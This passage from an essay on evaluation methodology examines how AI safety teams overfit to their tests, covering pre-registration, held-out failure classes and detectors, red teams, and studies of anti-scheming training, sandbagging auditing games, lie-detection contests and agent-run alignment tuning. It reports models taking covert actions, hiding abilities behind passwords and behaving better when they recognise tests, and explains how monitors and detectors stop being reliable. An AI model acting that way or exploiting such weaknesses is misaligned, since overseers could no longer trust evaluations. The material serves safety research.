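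Dwork and colleagues also found a method for which the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds of scoring and revision, but only slowly with the number of versions. If a team scores 20 versions together, uses the results to write 20 more, and scores those, it has scored 40 versions but responded to the data only once. A small team could apply this without the mathematics by looking at its validation scores every two weeks instead of every afternoon.

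These results don't show that a held-out failure class can be reused. They assume that the cases are independent draws from one population, and they apply only to conclusions about that population. With enough noise or enough requests, the filter team could keep an accurate estimate of how well its filter handles ciphers through hundreds of revisions. But in a test of the claim about new classes, each class is only one data point, and ten classes are far too few for any of these methods. Once the team has used its score on the table requests to improve the filter, it needs a new class for the next test. A team that expects to revise its filter for years should therefore open its held-out classes one or two at a time.

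### Held-out tests of training against scheming

In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which used far more varied tests than most safety work. The researchers tried to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. As a proxy, they measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained models to reason about written principles against covert action before acting.

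They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments, chosen to be very different from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. A model that had only learned to behave in the training environments would not have improved this much in such different ones. But 26 classes is a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random and the models had shown no failures in any of them, the upper bound on the share of failing classes would be 11%.

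The larger complication was that the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and wrote this in their reasoning. The researchers found evidence that this awareness affected behaviour: the more aware models were of a test, the fewer covert actions they took. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from recognising tests.

This limits even held-out classes, because the 26 evaluations differed in many respects but were all tests. If a model behaves well whenever it notices it is being tested, the evaluations are near-duplicates in the most important respect, and adding another 26 would not help. The missing class is situations that the model believes are real. These are difficult to build, and risky to use if they actually are real.

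### Keeping detectors in reserve

Some alignment researchers want to hold out detection methods as well as test cases. A developer may have several ways to detect misbehavior in a model, such as a judge that checks its answers, a monitor that checks its chain of thought and a probe of its internal activity. If the developer trains the model until the judge stops flagging its answers, passing the judge is no longer good evidence that the model behaves well, but the other two methods can still provide some evidence.

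Several people have proposed versions of this. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post from April 2026, recommends using some detectors in training and saving the rest for evaluation. It quotes an online comment by Bronson Schoen, first author of the anti-scheming study, who argued that "having a held out detector" is the central issue. He worried that AI companies would otherwise adopt a training method that seemed to remove bad behaviour, with no held-out detector to check whether it had.

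A detector can become less reliable even if the developer never trains on it, so a stricter version of the proposal divides the detectors by use. The developer trains on almost none of them, uses some to choose between versions of the training process, and reserves the best to check whether the finished model is still misaligned. The detectors used to choose between versions gradually become less reliable, as a validation set does, because the developer keeps whichever training process produces models they don't flag.

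Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, replied to Schoen that "held out detector" can mean many different things. If one simple probe stops working, a more complex probe or a probe for another concept may still work. He added that if developers train against a probe that stays fixed, they can probably train a new one afterwards that works, but if they retrain the probe every hundred steps, the model is more likely to lose whatever any such probe could detect. So a detector can be useless as a check even if nobody has trained against it.

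In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 training ideas, suppose training has made every model pass the first detector, only 10% of the models are aligned, and 90% of the aligned models pass a second detector. If only 10% of the misaligned models pass the second detector, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the second detector is so similar to the first that 80% of the misaligned models pass it, that chance is only 11%. The company has then learned almost nothing from holding the second detector back, since 10% of the models were aligned to begin with.

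Saving the best detector for evaluation also means training without it. A developer with one excellent detector and two poor ones might get a safer model by training on the excellent one, but would then have only the poor ones to check the result. The post's author favours training on some detectors, and perhaps many, provided that they are strong and varied. That is easier to accept if the developer has enough independent detectors to keep a good one out of training, but nobody has yet shown how many of the available methods are independent.

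## What does pre-registration add?

Holding out a failure class keeps the test cases away from the developers, but they can still decide after the test what counts as passing. Suppose the filter blocks 22 of 30 table requests, or 73%, but the team had hoped for 80%. Someone rereads the eight misses and decides that three weren't harmful. Without those three, the filter has blocked 22 of 27, or 81%. Pre-registration makes this change visible, because the team writes a dated record of the method, the test and the success criterion before anyone sees the results.

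### What to fix in advance

Vaccaro proposes a registration template for experiments on AI agents that covers most of what a safety test needs. Under it, researchers give the exact version of the model, the full text of every prompt, the judge's version and instructions, and a rule for handling malformed replies and refusals. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

Even when a study specifies an exact model version, it can run a different one by mistake. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the planned Gemini 3 Pro. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a program that guards against this by checking the model's identifier after every call and stopping if it doesn't match the registered one.

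A team should also decide in advance what it will claim if the method fails. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) set the wording of its claim for each possible outcome before any data was collected. When all three first-stage tests missed their registered thresholds, the claim for that outcome was already written.

A registration for the filter could fit on one page:

| Item | What the team commits to |
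|---|---|
| Method | Version 37 of the filter, with a digital fingerprint of its files and the exact version of its language model |
| Cases | 30 harmful requests from each of five failure classes that no developer has seen, plus 1,000 ordinary requests |
| Judge | Two outsiders label every request before the test, and nobody changes a label afterwards |
| Success | The filter blocks at least 24 of 30 requests in every class and at most 20 of the ordinary requests |
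| Exclusions | None; if the filter crashes, an outsider reruns that request once, and a second crash counts as an error |
| Runs | One run of the whole set |
| If it fails | The team publishes all the scores, names the failed classes and drops the words "in general" |
| History | The team wrote 37 versions and tested all of them on the same 60 requests |

The team can work out in advance how demanding this test is. Assuming the classes are independent, a filter that truly blocks 90% of requests in each class will fail at least one class about 12% of the time, and a filter that truly blocks 70% will pass all five about once in 10,000 tests. If the team finds a 12% chance of failure too high, it can collect more requests before it registers.

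The physics study locked its prompts, criteria and scoring scripts in version control so that later changes would show in the file history. That helps, but a team can rewrite a history that only it controls. A public registry such as the Open Science Framework, which Gringras used, records the date of the plan independently of the team.

### What registration leaves open

Registering before seeing any results prevents two of the four ways of inflating a score described earlier. The team can no longer use the results to choose a judge that gives higher scores or to decide which class to test for significance.

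Pre-registration alone doesn't stop a team from keeping the luckiest of several versions. If the team registered a test of the version that scored 81% by luck and ran it on the same 60 requests, that version would score 81% again.

Patching also remains possible unless the registered test uses new failure classes. A test on development cases, however carefully registered, still uses cases the team has already seen, and the team may even have chosen the judge because of its results on them.

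Vaccaro acknowledges that researchers can explore widely and then register only the version that worked. Her remedy is the history row in the table, which gives readers a reason to discount the score but doesn't correct it.

Researchers can keep a test out of development by choosing one that doesn't exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose this for studies that use language models to label data. Researchers register their prompts and settings, then run them on the first eligible model released afterwards.

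To evaluate the idea, Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on 20 models, using two questions for which the true effect was zero. In one task, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect failed to carry over to the next model in 73.9% of cases. In the other task, models judged which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories, and the figure was 72.7%. They also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment after testing 14 of the models and before the other six came out. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six failed to do so on the first new model.

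The food-diary result is less impressive than it looks. A false effect there meant that a model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, which would happen about 31% of the time by chance. If the models had chosen at random, about 69% of the false effects would therefore have disappeared on the next model. The protocol is still useful in such cases, because a false result disappears whether it came from luck or from tuning. The filter team could use the same protocol by registering a test on the next five jailbreak techniques that outsiders publish.

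### Rubin's objection

In *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, Rubin (2020) argues that readers don't need to know what researchers originally planned if the researchers give a good reason for their analysis, share their data and code, and check whether other reasonable analyses agree.

Rubin says forking paths don't matter if a p-value refers only to the analysis the researchers did. Suppose the filter team compares two equally good versions and runs a significance test on the cipher requests. On this view, the relevant repetitions of the study are those in which the team always tests the cipher requests. Only 5% of those repetitions would give a significant result, and the tests the team might have run on other classes are irrelevant.

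The team, however, chose ciphers because they showed the largest gain. Bi and colleagues also favour conditional inference, but they condition on whatever the analyst saw before choosing the test. Here, that means counting only the repetitions in which ciphers show the largest of the six gains. If the classes are independent and alike, about 26% of those repetitions give a significant result by chance. This is the same false-positive rate as before, so conditioning properly doesn't remove the problem.

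Rubin's argument is weaker when researchers have revised the method itself after seeing the cases. Suppose the patched filter would block only 70% of new requests. A filter with that true rate, fixed in advance, would block 57 or more of 60 requests about 1.5 times in a million. If the team treats its filter as the only possible one, it can claim that a score of 57 practically rules out a true rate of 70%. But the team kept patching until the filter blocked 57, so it would probably have reached that score even with a true rate of 70%. If the team instead conditions on everything it saw, including all 60 requests and the filter's result on each, no random variation is left for a significance test to use.

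Rubin's own standard also counts against the patched filter. He judges a hypothesis by whether it follows from theory and evidence that are independent of the result, regardless of when the researcher thought of it. Nobody could have derived the rule about retired chemists without seeing the request that featured one. The idea of judging an answer by what it would let the user do is more plausibly independent, even if a failure inspired it.

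Rubin's argument is stronger when the team publishes its filter, because anyone can then test it on new requests, and the result won't depend on how the team built it. But publishing the code isn't enough if nobody runs that test. Vaccaro points out that shared code reproduces the final version but doesn't show anything about earlier versions, and that busy reviewers are unlikely to try many alternatives.

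### Leaving room to explore

A team can develop its method without registering anything, studying failures and changing its mind as often as it likes, and then register only the final test. Requiring researchers to register every experiment would get in the way, because they often don't know what they are looking for, and some useful safety findings begin with a model doing something unexpected.

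In the research on emergent misalignment described earlier, hand-picked questions showed that the behaviour existed, and pre-registered questions gave a less selective estimate of how often it occurred.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, designed a two-part pre-registration form. Before training a model, researchers record the question, the outcome they want to predict, the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare against. They then develop the model freely. Before testing it, they record the final method and settings, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes to the first part.

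The first part matters because the definition of a problem can determine whether a model looks successful. In an example from Hofman and colleagues, a model can predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a social media post will be shared at least ten times, largely because few posts are. On the same data, a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. Someone who tried both could publish only the first result.

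Hofman and colleagues tried the form with six PhD students. In a 90-minute session that ended with an interview, each student filled in the form and built a model to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The researchers had to remind several of them to commit to specific choices before training their models. One student registered a plan to replace missing answers with the average, later decided the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan.

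Three students said they would stick to the plan after a disappointing test score. The other three, including two who had seen benefits in registration, said they would go back to the test data. The trial had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the form reduces overfitting. But if half of the people who have just filled in the form would reuse the test data, somebody else should keep it.

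Another approach lets researchers test several ideas without registering each one. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) describes a method in which researchers split their data in two and explore one part however they like. When they have a claim they believe, they test it on the other part and learn only whether it passed, not its score. If it fails, they can revise the claim and try again.

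This works because every answer before the first pass is a failure, so the researchers could in principle have written the whole series of claims beforehand by assuming that each one would fail. The ordinary correction for a fixed list of tests therefore applies. If each test has a false-positive probability of at most *p*, and the researchers stop after the first pass, the probability of a false pass in *s* attempts is at most *s* × *p*. If they continue until *k* claims have passed, the bound rises to *s*ᵏ × *p*.

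Suppose the filter team has 300 held-out requests of one kind and wants to show that its filter blocks more than 80% of such requests. With one attempt and a 5% significance threshold, the filter has to block about 252. To allow 20 attempts, the team divides the threshold by 20, and the filter then has to block about 260, only eight more.

New failure classes are harder to find. With one attempt, the team needed ten classes without a failure to put an upper bound of 26% on the share of failing classes. To keep that bound over as many as 20 attempts, the team needs 20 classes and can be told only whether the filter passed all of them. If the team learns that tables were the problem, it will probably write a rule for tables.

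The team would still need to register the pass mark and the maximum number of attempts, and to let someone else hold the cases. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that journals could hold them. They also recommend keeping another untouched set of cases if the researchers want to report how strong the result is, since they can't judge that from a pass alone.

### What happens to results in other sciences

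Vaccaro reports that registered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones, citing a 2021 study by Scheel and colleagues among others. Even Rubin accepts that registration leads researchers to report more null results, especially through registered reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the outcome.

If registration stops researchers from searching for positive results, we would expect fewer of them. But a journal that has already accepted a study can't reject it for a null result, so part of the difference may come from editors' decisions. Hofman and colleagues also warn that researchers who choose to register may already be more careful. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much registration changes an individual researcher's behaviour.

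Rubin also thinks null results are of little value, because failing to find an effect isn't evidence that there is none. This objection matters less for the filter's test. If the filter blocks only four of 30 table requests, the team has strong evidence of a weakness, and it committed to publishing that evidence when it registered the test.

### Registered safety studies

Gringras's study illustrates in detail what pre-registration can and can't do for safety research. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a task into parts. The pre-registered plan fixed the hypotheses, the scoring and the main statistical analysis, and specified that a difference of less than two percentage points would count as negligible.

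Two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within that margin. Without the margin, a researcher could have presented the same result as either dangerous or reassuring. Using a keyword-based refusal detector as the judge would also have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

Gringras listed his departures from the plan. He added a sixth model, changed the main statistical method and ran fewer alternative analyses than planned, and a configuration error halved the output limit for the scaffolds. The plan itself had a more serious problem. A benchmark registered as a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) actually asked factual questions about AI. He registered a replacement in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control.

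He also registered a second phase with new questions, but all 600 questions he used were already in the main study, and he didn't run the registered statistical tests. He describes those results as purely descriptive. A reader who saw only the word "pre-registered" wouldn't have known that the second phase departed from its plan.

*IatroBench* (2026), which measures how often models leave out medical information, departed further from its plan. The researchers had promised to exclude pilot data from the main analyses, but 540 of their 785 structured scores came from a pilot. They had also promised to check how well the judge agreed with physicians and revise its instructions if agreement was too low, but they never ran that check. Readers can see these departures because the paper compares the registered and actual analysis for each hypothesis.

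Some departures from a registered plan are hard to avoid. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) registered which pairs of jailbreak defences it would compare. One defence let nothing through under the first attack, so the researchers couldn't measure the pair that included it and added another pair. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the internal workings of Google's Gemma, registered the smallest effect that would count and a rule for reaching each verdict. The plan was revised once, and the researcher kept that revision on public record.

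*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which is not a safety study, has a much stricter rule under which any recorded departure makes every claim "descriptive only". The researchers applied this rule to their own fourth study. The rule is easy to check, but a trivial change has the same consequence as a serious one, which could tempt a team to leave small changes out of the record. The filter team could instead agree beforehand that replacing a broken server leaves its claim intact, while changing a label, a threshold or a test case makes the result exploratory.

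## What does an independent red team add?

A pre-registered test can still miss the requests that would beat the filter, because the filter team may never think of them. An independent red team consists of people outside the development team who choose their own ways to make the method fail. They bring different ideas and can look for weaknesses in the finished filter. But a red team can be independent in some ways and not in others.

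### What makes a red team independent

Who chooses the cases matters most for researcher overfitting. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI developers' own industry body, says that outside assessments can confirm a developer's evaluations, add methodological independence and supplement expertise. Confirmation alone adds little protection against overfitting. If the filter team hands outsiders its own 60 requests, they may catch a scoring mistake, but they will learn nothing about kinds of request that the 60 don't cover. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria, not just validate the approach a company has picked.

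Who chooses the testers also matters. Some companies let outsiders apply to test models before release. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) calls such programmes a useful first step but proposes protections for good-faith researchers that companies would have less control over.

Testers can look for gaps in the filter's instructions if they can read them, but have to guess if they see only refusals. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) describes a game in which one team hid a harmful behaviour in a model and another tried to identify the compromised model. With convolutional networks, an older kind of neural network often used on images, searchers who had hints identified the compromised model every time using one group of methods. With language models, the researchers concluded that effective methods need some hints about where the behaviour appears. A red team's report is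 therefore hard to interpret unless it describes what the testers knew.

Payment is harder to arrange. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it model access and free usage. A company that dislikes the results could withdraw both. METR has also tested some models, including two from DeepSeek, without the developer's involvement. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund, because charitable funding has been unpredictable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

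A red team with good access to a model may still need the developer's approval to publish a bad result. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the model's unedited reasoning but worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. That doesn't mean OpenAI changed the findings. After similar questions about METR's report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed, such as some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions or the tone.

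The power to approve reports before release matters more when readers can't tell how many went unpublished. Suppose the filter team hires five red teams, each with a 50% chance of finding a serious weakness, and can choose which reports to release. There is a 97% chance that at least one red team finds no serious weakness, and the filter team can publish only that team's report.

### Looking for the worst case

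A held-out set estimates how well a method does on average over a group of cases, while a red team looks for the cases on which it does worst. Suppose the filter blocks 95% of requests of 19 kinds but only 12% of a twentieth kind, for an average of about 91%. A held-out test on five kinds drawn at random has a three-in-four chance of missing the twentieth kind, in which case the reported rate will be 95%.

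Outsiders could instead try three requests of each kind, 60 in all, and see which get through. At least two of the three will get through 96% of the time for the weak kind, but less than 1% of the time for any one of the other kinds. They can then spend the rest of their time on the kind that looks weak.

Part of the red team's advantage is that they try all 20 kinds. The rest comes from choosing each request based on the finished filter and the results so far. If they read the filter's instructions and see that nothing covers a table with blank cells, they can try one next. Held-out requests can't be adapted this way because they were fixed months earlier.

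The resulting number also needs a different interpretation. If the outsiders report that 88% of their later requests got through, that is strong evidence against the claim that the filter blocks harmful requests in general, and a warning about what will happen once other people find the same weakness. It is not an estimate of how much the filter lets through in ordinary use.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues put twelve published defences through determined outside testing. The defences failed most of the time, although most of them had almost never failed in their developers' own tests.

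We can't attribute that whole gap to independence, because the outside testers also put in more effort and adapted their tests to each defence. To separate these factors, someone could ask the defences' developers to spend the same effort attacking their own work, and ask outsiders to only repeat the original tests. If the developers broke their own defences just as often as the outside testers had, the original problem was too little effort and adaptation rather than a lack of outsiders.

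The gap doesn't measure researcher overfitting either. Some researchers may have fitted their defence to the attacks they tested, while others may have tuned nothing and only tested against weak attacks. Either would produce a good published score and a bad outside one. Nine of the 14 testers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they weren't independent in every sense.

### Aletheia's Quest

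A lie-detection competition in the summer of 2026 came closer to separating outside cases from adaptive ones. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams made the test datasets in advance, and the organisers would rank detectors by their average AUROC across those datasets. Competitors could practise on other data but could not see the test sets.

In its call for dataset makers, *Red Team*, Cadenza Labs asked for lies that would be hard for current detectors to catch and that went beyond those in Liars' Bench. Each team would receive $10,000 and up to $2,000 for computing, plus $15,000 if it delivered what it had agreed with the organisers. The payment didn't depend on whether any detector failed. The teams had to deliver their datasets at least two weeks before the competition began and keep them private until it ended, so they could target known methods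 but not the detectors that people later entered.

Competitors could submit a detector every 30 minutes and see its score on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The research group EleutherAI, which led for most of the month, later reported that it had trained more than ten probes. Probes that looked good on the development data often scored at chance or below on the leaderboard's data.

The leaderboard became less useful near the top, where two of EleutherAI's submissions could differ by a few thousandths and still behave very differently on a kind of deception that was new to both. Iris was also too easy. A baseline that asked a language model to read the conversation scored 0.961 on Iris and about 0.56 on Notus, so the Iris half of the average did little to show which methods were better. In response, EleutherAI built its own collection of 28 varied test datasets.

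A team called SAIN had the best validation score at the end, about 0.97. The final test used ten held-out datasets, and Al Zami and colleagues could obtain what they needed for eight of them. Over those eight, the top entry in the track that allowed access to a model's internals averaged 0.868.

The drop of about ten points is some evidence of overfitting, but the two scores may come from different detectors, and the organisers had paid people to write lies that were hard to detect.

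The scores on individual datasets are more informative than the average. The best score was between 0.886 and 0.992 on six of the eight datasets and 0.865 on a seventh. On the eighth, named after the bluffing game Blood on the Clocktower, no entry scored above 0.610. For comparison, Al Zami and colleagues tried randomly chosen directions in the models' internal activity, and some of those reached 0.625. All the entries apparently shared a weakness that testing on a single set of outside cases might easily have missed.

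The competition also shows why outside cases don't replace pre-registration. Al Zami and colleagues froze their plan before reading any test data, and their main analysis left out the models' written reasoning. That analysis gave the score of 0.657 mentioned earlier, which would have put their detector 16th of 30. With the reasoning included, the detector scored 0.758 and would have come 7th. If they had been free to choose an analysis after seeing both scores, they could have defended either choice.

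### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and another team tries to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind game in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. That game inspired a harder test of whether investigators can tell a faulty model from a harmless one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. A red team of three or four people trained five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the models still had the ability. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead investigators.

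A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging. It had prepared most of its techniques beforehand and didn't know how the red team had trained the models. A referee enforced the rules. To win outright, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that any harmless one was. It also had to give understandable evidence for each accusation.

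The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones of sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it found the one it had missed, because training on a single worked example of a test question restored the hidden ability. But similar training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the blue team still classified only two of the five correctly.

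Five models are too few to estimate how often these techniques fail. Guessing by coin toss would get one or fewer of the five right 19% of the time. The two teams had played an easier practice game with simple models, in which reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly worked. The same methods then led to badly wrong conclusions about models that people had designed to defeat them.

After the game, the teams worked together knowing which models were sandbagging, and several other techniques looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this isn't strong evidence that the blue team could have won with them. People who know the answers can keep adjusting a technique until it identifies the right models, as the filter team did with its 60 requests.

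### When a red team finds nothing

A report that a red team found no serious problems means little unless readers know how hard the team looked. Suppose the filter has a weakness that takes testers 40 hours to find on average, with the same chance of success in each hour of searching. A 10-hour search will miss it 78% of the time, and a 160-hour search will miss it only about 2% of the time.

Hours are a crude measure, since testers differ in skill and access. It would be better to plant known weaknesses, as in auditing games, and count how many the testers find. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the filter has a serious weakness, and the red team never raises false alarms. If the team finds 60% of planted weaknesses, a clean report lowers the reader's estimate to 29%. If the team finds 95%, the estimate falls to about 5%. These figures are only a guide, because planted weaknesses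 may be easier or harder to find than real ones. It would also help to plant some harmless oddities to check for false alarms, since the sandbagging game produced three false accusations.

Every red team also has habits that limit what it tries. A team of linguists may test twenty languages but never try a table. If three teams each have an independent 40% chance of finding a weakness, at least one will find it 78% of the time. If all three learned their methods from the same few papers, that chance could stay close to 40%. Keeping teams apart helps preserve their differences, but it can also slow their learning. EleutherAI found the isolation of Aletheia's Quest frustrating and learned more from a short conversation with SAIN afterwards than in the previous two weeks.

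Any red team has trouble using failures it can't prove. In a test of lie detectors, the red team has to show that its model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is itself a form of lie detection, so the red team can include only lies that some method can expose, at least in some setting. A detector's score may therefore be too high, because the test leaves out lies that nobody can yet verify. Cooney and colleagues say more research is needed on whether making a lie detectable by one method also makes it easier for other methods to detect.

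### What happens after the report

Once the filter team reads the red team's report, the failures in it become development cases. The repaired filter's score on them is then weak evidence of how it will handle new cases, as is a score on a held-out set that has been reused too often.

A large part of a red team's job is to find failures so that someone can fix them, and it would be irresponsible to withhold a dangerous one to keep the test fresh. It is better to search the repaired filter again, preferably with different people. If the first red team needed five hours to find a serious weakness and an equally skilled second team needed 100, the filter has probably improved beyond the reported cases. That result applies only to the version the second team tested. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

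### When the worst case is too strict

Some safety methods only need to make an attack harder. Suppose that getting a harmful answer from a chatbot takes five minutes without a filter and six hours with one. A skilled red team would eventually get past the filter on every topic and could truthfully report that it failed each time, even though most people who might have misused the chatbot would have given up.

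A similar doubt applies to the sandbagging game, where the red team trained its models directly to hide their abilities. Taylor and colleagues say this setup represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, and that accidental sandbagging might be easier to detect. It could also be harder to detect, if a model reasoned about how to resist the investigation. A technique that failed in the game might still be worth using against faults that are less carefully hidden.

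The filter team can respond by claiming only what it needs, for example that skilled outsiders take at least six hours to get a harmful answer. A red team can test that claim by recording how long each success takes. But the delay may not last, because the first person to succeed can post the request online for everyone else to copy. The filter team would also have to measure how quickly it notices a shared request and blocks both it and its obvious variations.

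## What changes when AI agents do the tuning?

Suppose the filter team has AI agents do the patching and re-scoring. The agents might try 150 versions of the filter in two days, while the engineers tried 20 in several weeks. An agent that reads scores and keeps whatever changes raise them can overfit in the same ways as an engineer, but faster. Agents also make it easy to repeat a whole project under different conditions, so researchers can measure how much of the tuning carries over to new cases.

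### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about 30 minutes, received its scores and tried again. The agents shared results and code on a leaderboard.

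The agents tuned their methods on three to five public benchmarks per failure. The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, so an improvement from 60% to 80% would close half the gap. They combined these results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't score well by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

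For each failure, the researchers hid one more benchmark under an account whose files the agents couldn't read. A capability check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, reasoning and data. The system froze the paper before any result existed, so the agent couldn't adjust its explanation to fit the score. This works like pre-registering each version, but it doesn't limit how many versions an agent can try.

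For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If training had been as likely to hurt as to help, such a result would occur about once in 1,000 times. The researchers also used Petri, an automated audit in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. In audits of one, three and five turns, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every setting.

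In the capability check, scores on following precise instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because each fall was within its margin of error, and the check could only detect falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. But all ten scores are unlikely to have fallen by chance, so the training probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

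### Tuning on one benchmark or several

Chen and colleagues nearly ran the direct test suggested earlier, which compares tuning on one benchmark with tuning on several. They had one team of agents tune on a single prompt-injection benchmark, and three other teams each tune on a single benchmark of harmful requests.

| Benchmark the agents tuned on | Share of the gap closed on it | Result on benchmarks they didn't tune on |
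|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | 70.9% | Closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap on two others |
| HarmBench | 69.3% | Average change within 0.03 of zero |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | Average change within 0.03 of zero |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | Average change within 0.03 of zero |

The last three percentages are for the median agent's best method. The changes beside them are for each team's winner and use a scale from 0 to 1. Each winner improved on one unfamiliar benchmark and got worse on two.

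This comparison avoids a problem with the guardrail and lie-detector studies, where a drop in performance could mean that the new cases were harder. Agents that tuned on all three prompt-injection benchmarks improved all three, so it was possible to improve the two on which the single-benchmark team failed. Narrow training data probably explain part of that failure, but the agents chose those data themselves based on the score. Neither group trained a model on test examples. The main difference between them was the score that guided their choices, and researcher overfitting happens through such choices.

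The experiment is still imperfect because only one team tuned on the single prompt-injection benchmark, and the jailbreak teams had eight agents instead of five. The jailbreak teams also faced an extra check against refusing harmless requests. On HarmBench, the methods that failed this check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. One of the rejected models answered only 6% of harmless requests.

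Several benchmarks can also all test the same failure class. The researchers required each hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as the ones the agents tuned on. For deception, they distinguished lying under pressure from following an instruction to lie, so a hidden benchmark of instructed lies wouldn't have qualified. For power seeking, the hidden cases were unseen games from a collection the agents had already tuned on. The ten successes are therefore good evidence that the fixes work on new cases with the same cause, but much weaker evidence that they work on failures with new causes. The jailbreak result comes closest to a test on a held-out failure class, because its hidden benchmark used a family of attacks missing from the other benchmarks.

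### When the hidden benchmark became a validation set

The researchers used each hidden benchmark twice. They first checked whether the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model. This was a fair test because the leaderboard ranking was already fixed and did not depend on the hidden scores.

The researchers then wanted to run the audits and try a method on larger models. For each failure, they took the leading three methods and chose the one with the highest score on the hidden benchmark. As they say themselves, this choice used the benchmark as a validation set. If three methods were equally good and the benchmark had 200 questions, the highest of their scores would be about 3 points too high on average, assuming a true score near 50% and independent errors.

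The Petri audits could still serve as the test set because nobody had used them to choose anything. The chosen methods kept their advantage on new models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, but this evidence is not fully independent, because part of it comes from the hidden benchmark that had helped to choose them.

The audits weren't fully independent either. The researchers directed them at the same mechanisms as the benchmarks, and one Claude model acted as both auditor and judge of methods that another Claude model had designed. The audits would miss any kind of failure that both models overlook.

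For two of the failures, the researchers also audited methods lower on the leaderboard. The table gives the audit scores, from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile (near the bottom) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

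Methods in the middle of the leaderboard achieved nearly all of the audit gain. The winners scored much higher on the benchmarks but did little or no better in the audit. One would expect this if the last stage of tuning mostly fitted the benchmarks. But the researchers give other explanations, such as that small models may not be able to become much safer, or that gains may continue too slowly to show up with only four methods per failure. They leave the question open, which seems right.

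In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to raise the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a Petri audit. It tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best reached 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% is a development score, because the agent was trying to raise that same score, so the true difference between the two models could be larger than seven points.

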